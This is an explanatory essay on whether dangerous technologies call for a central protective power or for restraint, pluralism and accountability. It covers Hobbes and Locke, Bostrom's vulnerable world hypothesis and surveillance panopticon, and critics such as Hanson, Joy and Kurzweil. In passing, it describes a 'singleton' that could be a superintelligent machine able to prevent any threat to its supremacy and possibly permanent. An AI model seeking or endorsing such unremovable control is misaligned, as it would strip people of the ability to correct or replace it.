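# Central power, restraint, pluralism and accountability as responses to dangerous technologies

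## What the dispute is about

Here, a dangerous technology is one whose misuse, accidental effects or competitive use could cause harm on the scale of a whole society or more. Examples include nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, mass surveillance and artificial intelligence. People who agree that a technology is dangerous often disagree sharply about the remedy. Some want a power strong enough to contain it, such as a stronger weapon, a police force with global reach, or a single project that controls all work on the technology. Their critics think such a power would bring the danger back in another form, and prefer restraint, divided power, or rules that bind whoever is in charge.

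This dispute is much older than the technologies. In seventeenth-century England, people argued about whether they needed a king strong enough to stop them from killing one another, and what would then protect them from the king.

### Protection and its price

Thomas Hobbes started from the premise, in *Leviathan* (1651), that people are equal in that the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others, so nobody can safely ignore his neighbours. He listed three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people fight for gain; "diffidence" (distrust), which makes them fight for safety; and glory, which makes them fight for reputation.

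Hobbes's argument rests mainly on distrust. He thought that a person who fears attack has no better protection than to strike first and keep subduing others until he sees no power left that could endanger him. Hobbes called this anticipation. A few people who enjoy conquest are enough to make it necessary, because peaceable people who only defended themselves would not last long beside neighbours who kept growing stronger. The result is a state of war, by which he meant a constant readiness to fight more than the fighting itself. Nobody can count on keeping what they work for, so there is almost no farming, trade or learning.

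Hobbes saw a rational way out, in which each person gives up as much liberty against others as they will give up against him. But whoever disarms alone makes himself prey, and "covenants, without the sword, are but words", as he put it in a later chapter. He then rejected the less drastic remedies. A small group cannot protect its members, since a slight addition to the other side gives it enough advantage to encourage an attack. Members of a large crowd hinder one another if each follows his own judgement. An alliance formed for one war dissolves when the common enemy is gone. The only remedy left is for all to confer their power and strength on one man or one assembly, each promising every other to accept as his own whatever the sovereign does for peace and defence. The subjects make this promise to one another, and the sovereign promises nothing in return.

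Hobbes knew this was a great sacrifice. He replied to the complaint that subjects would be at the mercy of the ruler's passions by saying that the worst inconvenience of any government is barely noticeable compared with the miseries of civil war. In the decade before the book appeared, he had seen England go through a civil war, the execution of its king and the rise of a republic that depended on Oliver Cromwell's army.

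John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government*, published in 1689, that it is absurd to accept an absolute monarch in return for protection from one another. He conceded that such a monarch will usually provide laws and judges to settle disputes among his subjects. But he said any owner does as much for his animals, keeping them from hurting one another because they work for his profit. His objection was that nothing protects the subjects from the monarch himself. He compared people who accept this arrangement to people foolish enough to guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

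Locke argued that two people are in the state of nature with respect to each other whenever they have no common judge to appeal to. An absolute ruler has no judge above him, so he remains in the state of nature toward everyone he rules. His subjects are worse off than they would be facing a private enemy, because he commands far more force and they have lost the freedom to judge and defend their own rights. Locke also warned that a people may safely trust a first ruler of outstanding goodness without any other guarantee, but "successors of another stamp" then inherit the same unguarded power. He proposed giving lawmaking power to a collective body whose members must live under the laws they make.

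Hobbes and Locke both wanted a central power. Locke wanted a common umpire, with settled rules and the force to carry out its judgements. The University of Maryland's *A Political Treatise for the Ages* explains that he wrote against the absolutism of Charles II and James II and the theories that supported it, among them Robert Filmer's defence of the divine right of kings, so his lions were not aimed at Hobbes in particular. The two men disagreed about whether anyone can bind the protector without destroying the protection. Hobbes thought nobody could, because if ruler and subjects disagree about whether the ruler has broken the terms, and no judge stands over both, force decides the matter again. Locke thought that a protector whom nobody can bind gives no protection.

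They also disagreed about how bad life without a protector is, which affects how much a protector may reasonably ask. In Locke's state of nature, a law of reason forbids people to harm one another, but the peace is precarious because no one enforces that law. A person who expects certain ruin without a central power will accept terms that one who expects inconvenience and occasional violence will refuse.

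A century later James Madison, in *Federalist 51* (1788), one of the essays defending the proposed United States constitution, treated the two fears as a single design problem. Because neither the governed nor their governors are angels, he argued, a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. He thought elections were the main check on government, but not a sufficient one. He also wanted each department of government to be independent, and its officials to have the legal means and personal motives to resist the other departments. He considered the Hobbesian alternative, a power "independent of the society itself" that would protect the weak from the strong, but called it a precarious security because it might side with the oppressors or turn on both parties.

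All this concerns life inside one state and does not automatically apply to relations between states. Hobbes observed that kings stand toward one another like gladiators, weapons pointed and eyes fixed, but he did not conclude that they too need a ruler over them. Their forts and guns protected their subjects' industry, so the standoff did not cause the misery that individuals suffer without law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* accordingly counts him, with Rousseau and Kant, among those sceptical of world government as a cure for war. *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (Sætra, 2022) argues that Hobbes's premises nevertheless lead to world government. Dangerous technology gives that reading some support, since Hobbes's exemption for states depends on their weapons leaving the farms and workshops behind the frontier more or less intact. The best-known modern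 argument in this line is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger.

Locke's worry also applies to a world government, where philosophers call it the tyranny argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it as the objection that a world government would descend into a global tyranny. Not everyone accepts it. Koenig-Archibugi, in *The controversial case for a world government*, argues that such a government may be more plausible and more desirable than its reputation suggests.

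### Four responses

A counter-power is a force built to contain a dangerous technology by being stronger than anyone who might use it. Soon after the atomic bomb appeared, Albert Einstein wanted its secret committed to a world government rather than to the United Nations or the Soviet Union, according to Time's *Einstein on Politics*. A single country could also serve as a counter-power. Russell (1945), in *The Bomb and Civilization*, hoped that one country would emerge from the next world war strong enough to impose a "peaceful hegemony" on the rest. Counter-powers usually involve centralisation, which means placing decisions about a technology, or the means to enforce them, in one body. Centralisation can exist without superior force, as when governments let a single agency license all work on a pathogen.

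Restraint means choosing not to develop, hold or use a technology, alone or by agreement. A government that closes its biological weapons programme practises restraint, whether or not its rivals do the same. The bargain that Hobbes thought reason recommends is restraint by agreement. He doubted that such agreements would hold without a power to enforce them, and this is still the standard doubt about them.

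Under pluralism, several independent centres of power check one another and none can rule the rest. In Madison's federation, the textbook example, the people divide power first between the states and the national government, and then among separate departments within each. Having many actors is not enough for pluralism. Fifty laboratories that all answer to one ministry are a single centre of power, and a system of a hundred weak states and one overwhelmingly powerful state is not plural either.

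Accountability and pluralism are easily confused because both limit the powerful. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability more narrowly, as the right of some actors to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. This requires information about what the power-holder did, and both sides must accept the standards and the judge as legitimate. The American constitution contains both kinds of limit. The president's veto is a check because it makes one institution's ability to act depend on another's cooperation. Impeachment is accountability because it comes after the act, although the prospect of it may deter. By this definition, rival states that hold one another back with threats are not accountable to one another, even if the threats work well.

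Grant and Keohane also distinguish two views of who may judge how power is used: those who entrusted it, or those affected by its use. For a global protector, these would be very different groups. An inspectorate could be fully accountable to the governments that founded it but not at all accountable to the scientists whose laboratories it enters.

All four responses can be combined. For example, states could sign a treaty giving up a class of weapon and create an international force to stop violators. A council could dismiss the force's commander for breaking published rules, and member states could keep their own courts, armies and detection networks. Madison's own government also combined responses, since its central power was both divided and accountable. Restraint in particular often depends on another response, because a promise to disarm is more credible when somebody can detect and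 punish a breach.

Combining these responses creates tension. A council can sanction an enforcement force only if it has some power the force cannot override, but each power withheld from the force leaves it a little less able to overwhelm a determined violator. Most serious proposals try to find a tolerable balance between those two needs. We learn little by asking whether someone is for or against central power until we know how much power, over what, and who can take it away.

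### What "reproduces the danger" can mean

Critics of counter-powers say that the cure reproduces the disease. This phrase covers at least four claims, and an argument for one does not support the others.

One charge against a central protector is that it holds the same destructive means as the people it guards against. If a world authority had nuclear weapons, thieves could steal them, officers could misuse them and faulty equipment could set them off. Whether the charge applies to a given proposal depends on what the protector would hold. It does not apply to an inspectorate that owns no weapons and keeps no dangerous samples. Where it does apply, evidence is still needed on whether the destructive means are safer with the protector than with whoever would otherwise have them.

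A different claim is that building the protector starts a race. Steps that one side takes for its own safety can make others less safe and lead them to arm, a pattern that scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. Hobbes described the same pressure among individuals, which he called anticipation. The harm arises while the protector is being built, and it can arise even if the finished power would have been benign, because rivals cannot know that in advance. To support the claim, one has to show how rivals reacted and that they would not have armed anyway.

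Locke's lion illustrates a third claim, that the intended holders of the power will abuse it or that people will capture the protective institution and use it for their own ends. Capture could happen through a coup, a rigged appointment or a slow drift of staff toward one faction. The relevant evidence is the record of comparable institutions, including those that stayed within their limits. How a power began is a poor substitute for that record. Scholars also disagree about how much a state's origin matters in Immanuel Kant's warning that a world state would be a "soulless despotism". Pauline Kleingeld reads him as objecting only to a world state formed by violence, while *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* argues that whether a state is despotic depends on how it governs now.

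The remaining claim is that the power could become permanent. Lock-in is a state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer change. In Locke's story, the people suffer under bad successors but then correct their mistake by setting up a legislature. A protector that can prevent every threat to its own position might make such a correction impossible. This would matter even under a mild government, because a serious error in its principles would persist. Anyone who makes this claim has to explain why the things that have ended other regimes, such as the death of rulers, revolt, foreign rivals and defecting officials, would not end this one.

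The four do not always occur together. A short-lived tyranny is abusive but not permanent, and an unarmed monitoring agency could be captured and then last for centuries. The safeguards also conflict with one another. Strict secrecy makes the protector's weapons harder to steal, but it alarms rivals, who must guess at what it hides, and it deprives overseers of the information they need to hold the protector accountable.

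### Where the danger comes from

The threat that the protector is supposed to guard against matters just as much. Malicious individuals, rival states and accidents are different problems, and a response that suits one may be useless against another.

Hobbes observed that even a weak man can kill a strong one by plotting in secret, and a malicious individual today may also have a laboratory. Restraint among states does not bind him, although it can reduce the amount of dangerous material he can get. Threats may not deter him if he is willing to die, and a balance of power between governments does not constrain him. The case for central power is strongest here because someone has to find him before he acts. For the same reason, proposals aimed at him tend to involve watching everyone. The pluralist alternative is to limit the harm an attack can do, using vaccines, detectors and sturdier infrastructure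 controlled by many different groups.

Rival states, which Hobbes compared to gladiators, are few and visible, and they have cities and governments to lose, so threats and treaties can influence them. But no ordinary police force can arrest a nuclear-armed government, and trying to build one that could is the step most likely to set off an arms race. Surveillance of private citizens is useful against lone attackers but does little to stop a state that builds a weapon on purpose.

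Accidents fit the inherited argument worst, because Hobbes wrote about enemies and there is no enemy in a laboratory leak or a false radar alarm. Superior force cannot deter an event that nobody chose, though the threat of penalties can make people more careful. Restraint helps directly, since a weapon that nobody built cannot go off by mistake. Centralisation could help or harm, because a single body can impose either a good or a bad safety standard on everybody. Having many independent holders creates more places for something to go wrong, but also more outsiders able to notice when it does.

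Real cases mix the three. States in a race may hurry their engineers and so cause accidents, and a government may mistake an accident for an attack. A thief may steal a pathogen from a programme that a state set up to defend itself against another state.

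## The case for a central power strong enough to contain a technology

Atomic bombs are hard to make. Each one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are so difficult and expensive to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Nobody knew this in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard first thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom (2019) introduced his vulnerable world hypothesis by considering what would have happened if atomic bombs had turned out to be easy to make.

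### Easy nukes

In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard realises that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He wants to keep this secret but cannot do it alone, because other physicists will have the same idea. Few will stop publishing if he doesn't tell them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Meanwhile physics advances, and before long any inventive science student could work out the method.

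Suppose Szilard persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government would have to close university departments without giving a reason. Some of the dismissed physicists would guess the reason, and some of those would talk. Scientists abroad would make the discovery for themselves. The government could instead try to get rid of the ingredients. No civilisation can give up metal. A government could ban glass and seize batteries, but it would never find them all.

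Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people curious to see what would happen would then destroy many cities. In his optimistic version, the survivors leave the cities and live without glass or electricity, under strict surveillance, and anyone who keeps the banned materials faces punishments as harsh as execution on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb. Even then, the danger would return once people could make glass and electricity again, because they would remember or rediscover the method.

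The story does not show that any such technology exists, only that people did not avoid this outcome through foresight, since nobody chose the physics that makes a bomb hard to build. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

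### The semi-anarchic default condition

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, a technology that is extremely likely to devastate civilisation unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That death toll, as a share of population, is more than double that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He chose a threshold below extinction but bad enough that even people who distrust surveillance or world government might accept them to avoid it.

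The condition has three features. First, states lack the capacity for preventive policing that would make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, global governance is limited, with no reliable way to make states cooperate when they think their vital security is at stake. Third, motives are diverse. Many people and governments pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

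Bostrom calls the world's present condition "semi-anarchic" because anarchy is a matter of degree. Every well-run state forbids and punishes murder, but some murders still happen. Societies survive them because one murderer can do only limited damage.

### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes are a type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably devastate civilisation with it. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if they could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and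 biological weapons.

In a type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. Many strategists think the Cold War had become more stable by the mid-1960s because each superpower could retaliate after a surprise attack, partly with missiles on submarines the other side could not find. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have come through fairly well and the other would have perished, so fear alone could have started a war, as in Hobbes's account of anticipation. Bostrom adds that a race to build superintelligent machines could similarly force a leading developer to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

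In a type-2b vulnerability, a very large number of people each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating. None of them has to be malicious or powerful. Bostrom's example is a world in which greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3, fossil fuels are cheaper, and clean energy is harder to develop.

Finally, type 0 technologies carry a hidden risk and cause devastation by accident when somebody first uses them. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists calculated that their Castle Bravo test would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the calculation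 of the bomb's yield rather than the one about igniting the atmosphere.

He restricts type 0 to cases of bad luck, in which even perfectly coordinated governments would wrongly judge the technology worth using. If the wartime scientists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. That would count as type 2a, because the incentive to race would have caused any resulting disaster.

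### Why he finds the milder remedies insufficient

The definition of the hypothesis suggests four ways to avoid the danger: stopping technological development, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively, or governing states far more effectively. Bostrom thinks the first two can only partly solve the problem.

Giving up technology in general would mean ending almost all invention everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour giving up particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bomb material cheaper. He also recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. This can gain time, but it offers no lasting solution if destruction remains easier than defence however far technology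 advances. Critics who want widely shared defences dispute how often destruction will keep that advantage.

Changing motives works best for type 2a, where the actors are few. Nobody would worry much about a first strike if the nuclear powers felt about one another as Finland and Sweden do. For type 2b, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects that savings of less than 1 per cent would tempt half the world. Persuading people to forgo savings of up to 2 per cent, instead of 1, would then help only in the narrow range of cases where the action saves between 1 and 2 per cent.

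For type 1, Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because so little is known about how many attackers a future weapon would require to cause devastation. The number might be one, ten, a hundred or many thousands, and he treats each factor of ten as about equally likely. If one attacker is enough, halving the residual does not help at all. A residual of 8,000 people, for example, spans a little under four factors of ten. Halving it to 4,000 removes about 0.3 of a factor of ten, which reduces the risk by about 8 per cent.

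Deterrence fails against people who are willing to die, even if the police are certain to catch them. Censorship delays a discovery but does not prevent others from repeating it. Controls on materials help when the materials are rare, as uranium is, but not when they are as common as glass and batteries. One actor's extra caution may prevent a type-0 accident, unless a less careful actor then tries the same thing.

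### What policing would have to achieve

That leaves preventive policing for type 1, which means watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would attempt an attack and could not be deterred, though he gives no data for the figure. As an illustration, one in a million among 8 billion people is 8,000. If each of them had the means and made one attempt, the police would have to stop more than 99.9875 per cent of attempts (7,999 in 8,000) to keep the expected number of successful attacks below one.

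Even this standard may be too lenient. If a single attack could kill billions, an average of nearly one successful attack is too many, and cutting the chance of any success to about 1 per cent requires stopping 99.999875 per cent of attacks. If devastation requires a hundred ruined cities, stopping slightly more than 98.75 per cent is enough. The required rate also depends on how many people can use the weapon. If only one person in ten thousand has the skill, and would-be destroyers are no more skilled than anyone else, on average fewer than one person in the world has both the skill and the motive.

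False alarms matter as well. A hypothetical system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 8 million innocent people while looking for 8,000 plotters, or a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which is a tenth as many as this system would flag.

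Bostrom describes a possible form of very intensive surveillance, which he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder that people could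 also use such a system for other purposes.

He calculates that if the cost of monitoring one person fell to around $140 a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that is $1.12 trillion a year. He treats $140 as a price that would make the system affordable and does not claim that anyone could build it for that. At that price, he thinks it would probably save money overall because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. He also mentions a smaller version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag, though this depends on knowing in advance whom to list.

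### When policing needs a government above it

Because a state that watches its citizens perfectly can still attack its neighbours, Bostrom turns to global governance for type 2a. By this he means a reliable capacity to make states cooperate even when this conflicts with their vital interests. A global institution could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and verify compliance with inspections as intrusive as necessary. It might also keep a nuclear arsenal in case a state broke the agreement. Better domestic surveillance might help states verify treaties, but he thinks it could just as easily make type 2a worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

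Type 2b also calls mainly for global governance, because the difficulty is getting enough states to adopt the rules. Dangerous emissions build up slowly, so governments can punish polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape. Bostrom allows for exceptions where closer policing would matter, such as an invention that made organised crime far easier to expand.

Some type-1 vulnerabilities need both preventive policing and strong global governance. If one person with a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its people would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it is otherwise well governed and refuses because its constitution protects privacy. Strong global governance would compel it to comply. This extends the argument from lone attackers to sovereign states and makes the proposal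 much more demanding than better policing at home.

The remedies work least well against type-0 vulnerabilities. A world authority could enforce a long delay before a risky experiment, which no single laboratory can do. But in a true type-0 case, the authority would have looked at the evidence and approved the experiment. Bostrom therefore claims only that policing and governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, and he notes that leaders with such powers might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions.

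### Rivals who would all prefer to stop

Competition provides an argument for central power even when nobody is malicious and no discovery is unlucky. Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to build a dangerous weapon. As an illustration, say each rival values a world where neither builds at 3, a world where both build at 1, building alone at 4, and being the only one to refrain at 0. Each rival then gains a point by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both refrained.

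Promises do not change these payoffs, but a penalty does. With a 2-point penalty for building, building alone yields only 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and building when the other builds yields minus 1, less than the 0 from refraining. Both rivals now refrain, so neither is penalized. The penalty must be credible against the stronger rival too, which suggests the need for an enforcer with power over both.

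In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls the most general form of such an enforcer a singleton. This is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy and can control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else, and it may allow great diversity beneath it. All singletons can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's examples of these problems include arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, and a single state or group using a technological lead to harm everyone else.

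He thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands to nation states and then to international institutions. This is a forecast, not a recommendation. He warns that a bad singleton might be permanently stable, and that there would be no other states to overtake it, accept its emigrants or serve as a better example.

One response is that rivals are rarely as selfish as the argument assumes. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* answers an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the name Moloch for competition that forces people to sacrifice what they value. It argues that he was too pessimistic because niceness can win if people are 95 per cent selfish instead of completely selfish. But a little goodwill is enough only when the temptation to abandon restraint is small. In the example above, suppose each rival gives the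 other's result one-twentieth of the weight it gives its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 3.15 instead of 3, which would be enough if building alone were worth 3.1 but is well short of the 4 it is worth in the example.

A better objection is that rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating without an authority above them, and states do sometimes cooperate this way. Bostrom himself cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a success. So competition alone does not mean that the world needs a singleton. The argument for a singleton is strongest where the gain from cheating is large and the first betrayal could be decisive, because the victim may then be unable to retaliate.

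### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that there is a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not judge whether the reasons against these measures are stronger. He writes that he says "almost nothing about the potential downsides" because he considers them well known, but he lists several, including that the measures could protect despots from rebellion and that a harmful ideology or special interest could capture a world government.

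The powers that the argument supports are also narrow, since they need only stop acts that almost everybody condemns and settle disputes that could end in devastation. Alarmingly, though, the argument does not require these powers to be legitimate. Bostrom concedes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be sufficient.

Bostrom considers building a surveillance system before a specific danger appears and leaving it mostly unused. He argues that the system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within hours or days. International agreement is also slow, and decades of obvious nuclear danger produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom admits that the result would be a system for "turnkey totalitarianism". As a safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission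 before the system can operate, but he leaves open whether this would work in practice.

The immediate steps he recommends are much smaller and mostly in biology. They include background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of equipment and stricter checks on buyers of biological supplies. A government could take all of these steps without accepting the larger argument.

### Hanson's objections

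In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage, a belief then common among people in technology. He had seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapons' theoretical lethality. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and heavier weapons required large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

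The best reply is that a black ball need not follow a trend. If easy nukes had been possible, a chart of the damage done by individuals would have looked flat until the discovery and then jumped. The data also don't support the objection for type 2a, since Sandberg's index shows an enormous increase in what states can do. And the evidence Hanson cited is from 2018 or earlier, so it cannot settle what later technologies make possible. The objection still has some force, because the strength of Bostrom's reason depends on the probability of a black ball, and nobody can estimate that probability well if the danger gives no sign in advance.

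Hanson also fears that reasoning from unlikely extremes makes bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Someone can always match an extreme story that favours more government with one that favours less. He accepts that Bostrom may look for unfamiliar benefits of governance, but thinks researchers should look equally hard for unfamiliar harms. He worries too that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing the policy response to speculation about nanotechnology.

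Bostrom can reply that ignoring extreme cases is also a policy, and a poor one if the world might not recover from a single one. He can add that he never offered a complete accounting. These replies answer the charge of bias, but a decision in favour of central power also requires an equally serious study of how such a power might fail. Hanson concluded more modestly that the priority should be to improve governance, so that people can have more of its benefits with fewer of its drawbacks.

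### Who the destroyers are, and where the black balls lie

Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual mainly as a number. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, asks who these people are and what made them that way. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, surveillance could increase the danger it is supposed to contain, because oppressive policing would create more people who want to destroy everything, which would justify still more policing. He recommends resisting totalitarianism and deradicalising those it has damaged.

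A novel can illustrate this mechanism but cannot show how common it is. Even if the effect is real, its importance depends on how well the surveillance works. If the police stop 99 per cent of 8,000 attackers, 80 get through. If their methods double the number of attackers, 160 get through, which is still far fewer than 8,000. Surveillance that catches only half the attackers while doubling their number achieves nothing. And if a single attack would devastate civilisation, stopping 99 per cent of attackers provides little safety, even if a deradicalisation programme halves the number who get through. Ćirković answers that reducing this number would still give civilisation more time, and that some attacks probably need several people working together.

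He also objects that drawing balls blindly from an urn makes invention look random, when engineers build each technology from earlier ones in steps they can explain. He would use methods such as expert surveys and patent analysis to map possible technologies in advance, much like the "technology tree" in strategy games. Governments could then identify and avoid dangerous branches. He compares this to the work of a car mechanic, who knows which groups of parts tend to fail without knowing every part in detail.

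Bostrom already accepts part of this, since his policy of slowing dangerous technologies assumes that people can recognise some of them early. A map would help direct narrow controls to the right places and reduce the need for general surveillance. But the mechanic relies on having seen many cars fail, experience that nobody has with black balls, and the Castle Bravo scientists misjudged a bomb they had designed. A good map would also show attackers where to look, so its makers would face Szilard's dilemma about whom to tell. Somebody would have to control access to the map and stop people from exploring the forbidden branches, and for an easy technology that again means policing individuals. Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and concedes that, in an unlucky enough world, something like the High-tech Panopticon could be necessary.

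## How a protective power can become the danger

Bostrom's remedies work only if the protective system does what its founders intended. Critics have described several ways it might not. Most involve someone abusing the system, but it could also do terrible harm while everyone involved means well.

### A shield that attacks what it protects

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed technology in which tiny machines would build products atom by atom, including copies of themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler, who made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), also warned that artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People in the field nicknamed this "gray goo". The machines would multiply too fast for anyone to improvise a defence. If a machine copied itself every 15 minutes, for example, it would have about a trillion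 descendants after ten hours.

Drexler therefore proposed building the defence in advance. His "active shield" would act as an immune system for the biosphere, using nanomachines to destroy any dangerous replicator, whether it escaped from a laboratory or someone released it on purpose.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, criticized the idea of a shield against gray goo, or dangerous self-replicating machines, in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in Wired (2000). He thought the shield would itself be extremely dangerous, because nothing could prevent it from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere. The shield has to be present almost everywhere and act faster than people can deliberate. It also has to tell dangerous replicators from harmless ones, and every living thing on Earth is a replicator. If its designers get that distinction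 slightly wrong, or somebody alters its list of targets, the shield could attack plants or bacteria with the speed and reach meant for gray goo.

Joy thought this problem was general. He quoted the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. Clarke dismissed the idea of a national shield as nonsense. He suspected that a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but expected the technology to also produce weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with ballistic missiles any more. Joy claimed that shields against robotics and genetic engineering would similarly have side effects at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves, and that nobody could build them in time.

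Joy's objection to shields is too sweeping. A vaccine protects against a pathogen without giving its owner a worse one. The human immune system sometimes attacks the body, but nearly everyone is better off with one. The objection does apply to defences that act on their own, over a wide area, with as much destructive power as the threat. Engineers could make such a shield safer by building machines that can't copy themselves, or that only detect replicators and let people decide how to respond. Either change would slow the response, though, and speed was the reason for having an active shield. Another option is to have several shields with different owners. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler started, later used the subtitle "Multipolar Active Shields" for its chapter on defending against physical threats.

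The nanotechnology chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) explains that Drexler's fear of an accidental release of self-replicating machines, or gray goo, relied on a model of manufacturing that is now obsolete. Later designs put the work inside a closed desktop factory, which doesn't need machines that roam and feed on their surroundings. Somebody could still build such machines deliberately, though for most purposes they would be clumsier weapons than machines that don't replicate. The case for a permanent worldwide shield against gray goo is therefore weaker than it looked in 1986, but operating one would be no less dangerous.

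### The enforcement problem in Joy's alternative

Joy's own remedy was relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. This would still need someone powerful to enforce it. Governments had been able to do military nuclear research in national laboratories, and radioactivity is easy to measure. But companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for sale, and the commercial work looked much like the dangerous work. Joy therefore thought that checking compliance would require inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and partly in cyberspace. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists to take something like a Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

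The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* that nobody could simply call off nanotechnology, because it came from a long trend towards smaller devices and many groups were working on it for different reasons. Any company or country that gave it up, he argued, would be committing economic suicide. He also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, beyond the reach of ethical rules and regulators, and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. In a later book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he added that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress on all these fronts.

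If banned work continues in secret, as Kurzweil argues it would, a government that is serious about the ban has to look for hidden laboratories, and it can't find them by inspecting only the people who register. The wider the ban, the more places the government has to search. Someone who rejects a central protector because of its reach, but wants a broad ban on knowledge, may need an inspectorate with the same reach.

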